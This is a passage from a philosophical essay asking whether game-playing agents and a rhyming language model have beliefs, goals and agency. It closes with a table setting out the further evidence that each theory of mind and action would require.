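Goldstein and Levinstein are most concerned about stability. If a small change in the wording of a prompt makes a model behave very differently, it is hard to see its behaviour as pursuing one goal. They find some evidence of flexible strategy in bargaining games. In one study, ChatGPT-3 offered its partner a larger share if it had previously played the partner's role. Software agents provide stronger evidence because they carry out much longer plans. But users set these agents' goals, many keep no memory between sessions, and their training may have given them a mix of tendencies rather than a coherent set of desires.

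Goldstein and Levinstein suggest two possible explanations for the varied behaviour of language models. Each conversation may involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires, or the behaviour may serve one stable goal, such as pleasing the user. They leave open whether language models have robust dispositions to act.

This problem is less serious for the game networks. The Sokoban agent sometimes changes its route when researchers move it by one square, but its goal is still to put boxes on targets, and people also take different routes to the same place. Leela's goal is stable too, unless its preference for safe play counts as a competing goal. Researchers could test the couplet model by rewording the request in many ways and seeing how often it still prepares an ending and writes towards it.

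### What evidence is still missing?

The table lists the further evidence each view requires. The first four rows concern belief or intelligence, the fifth concerns how to test for mental states, and the last four concern action and engagement with the world.

| View | Leela | Sokoban agent | Rhyming language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Representationalism | The same represented move serving different goals | Different states for a route it expects and a route it pursues | A representation that the line will end in a word, beyond the word itself |
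| Dennett's intentional stance | Nothing more for beliefs about chess; for a belief about one future move, behaviour that is hard to predict without it | Nothing more for simple beliefs about the level | Lines that are easier to predict if we assume the model is aiming at a particular ending |
| Schwitzgebel's dispositional view | Other signs of the belief, such as reports and inferences; consciousness for full belief | The same | Consistent answers about the coming rhyme that match the line; consciousness for full belief |
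| Block's psychologism | Lookahead in ordinary games as well as selected puzzles | Problem-solving that extends beyond pushing boxes | Endings that the model works out and does not recall |
| Friedman and Duede's behavioural approach | Tests with varied opponents and goals, including failures | Tests with changed rules and goals | Tests with varied conversations, evidence and stakes |
| Shanahan's view of belief | An expectation that changes when the opponent does something surprising | A rule about pushing that changes when boxes move differently | A way to check its words against something outside the text |
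| Frankish's view of action | A reason to attribute any desire beyond playing chess | A reason to attribute any desire beyond solving levels | Needs that communication would satisfy |
| Butlin's view of agency | Learning from the results of its own moves | Nothing more for minimal agency; for acting for reasons, a case that building paths counts as search with a model | Evidence that rewards for its own answers shaped the planning |
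| Goldstein and Levinstein on action | Stable pursuit of winning where safe play conflicts with it | The same goal pursued in a wider range of settings | Plans that survive changes in the wording of the prompt |
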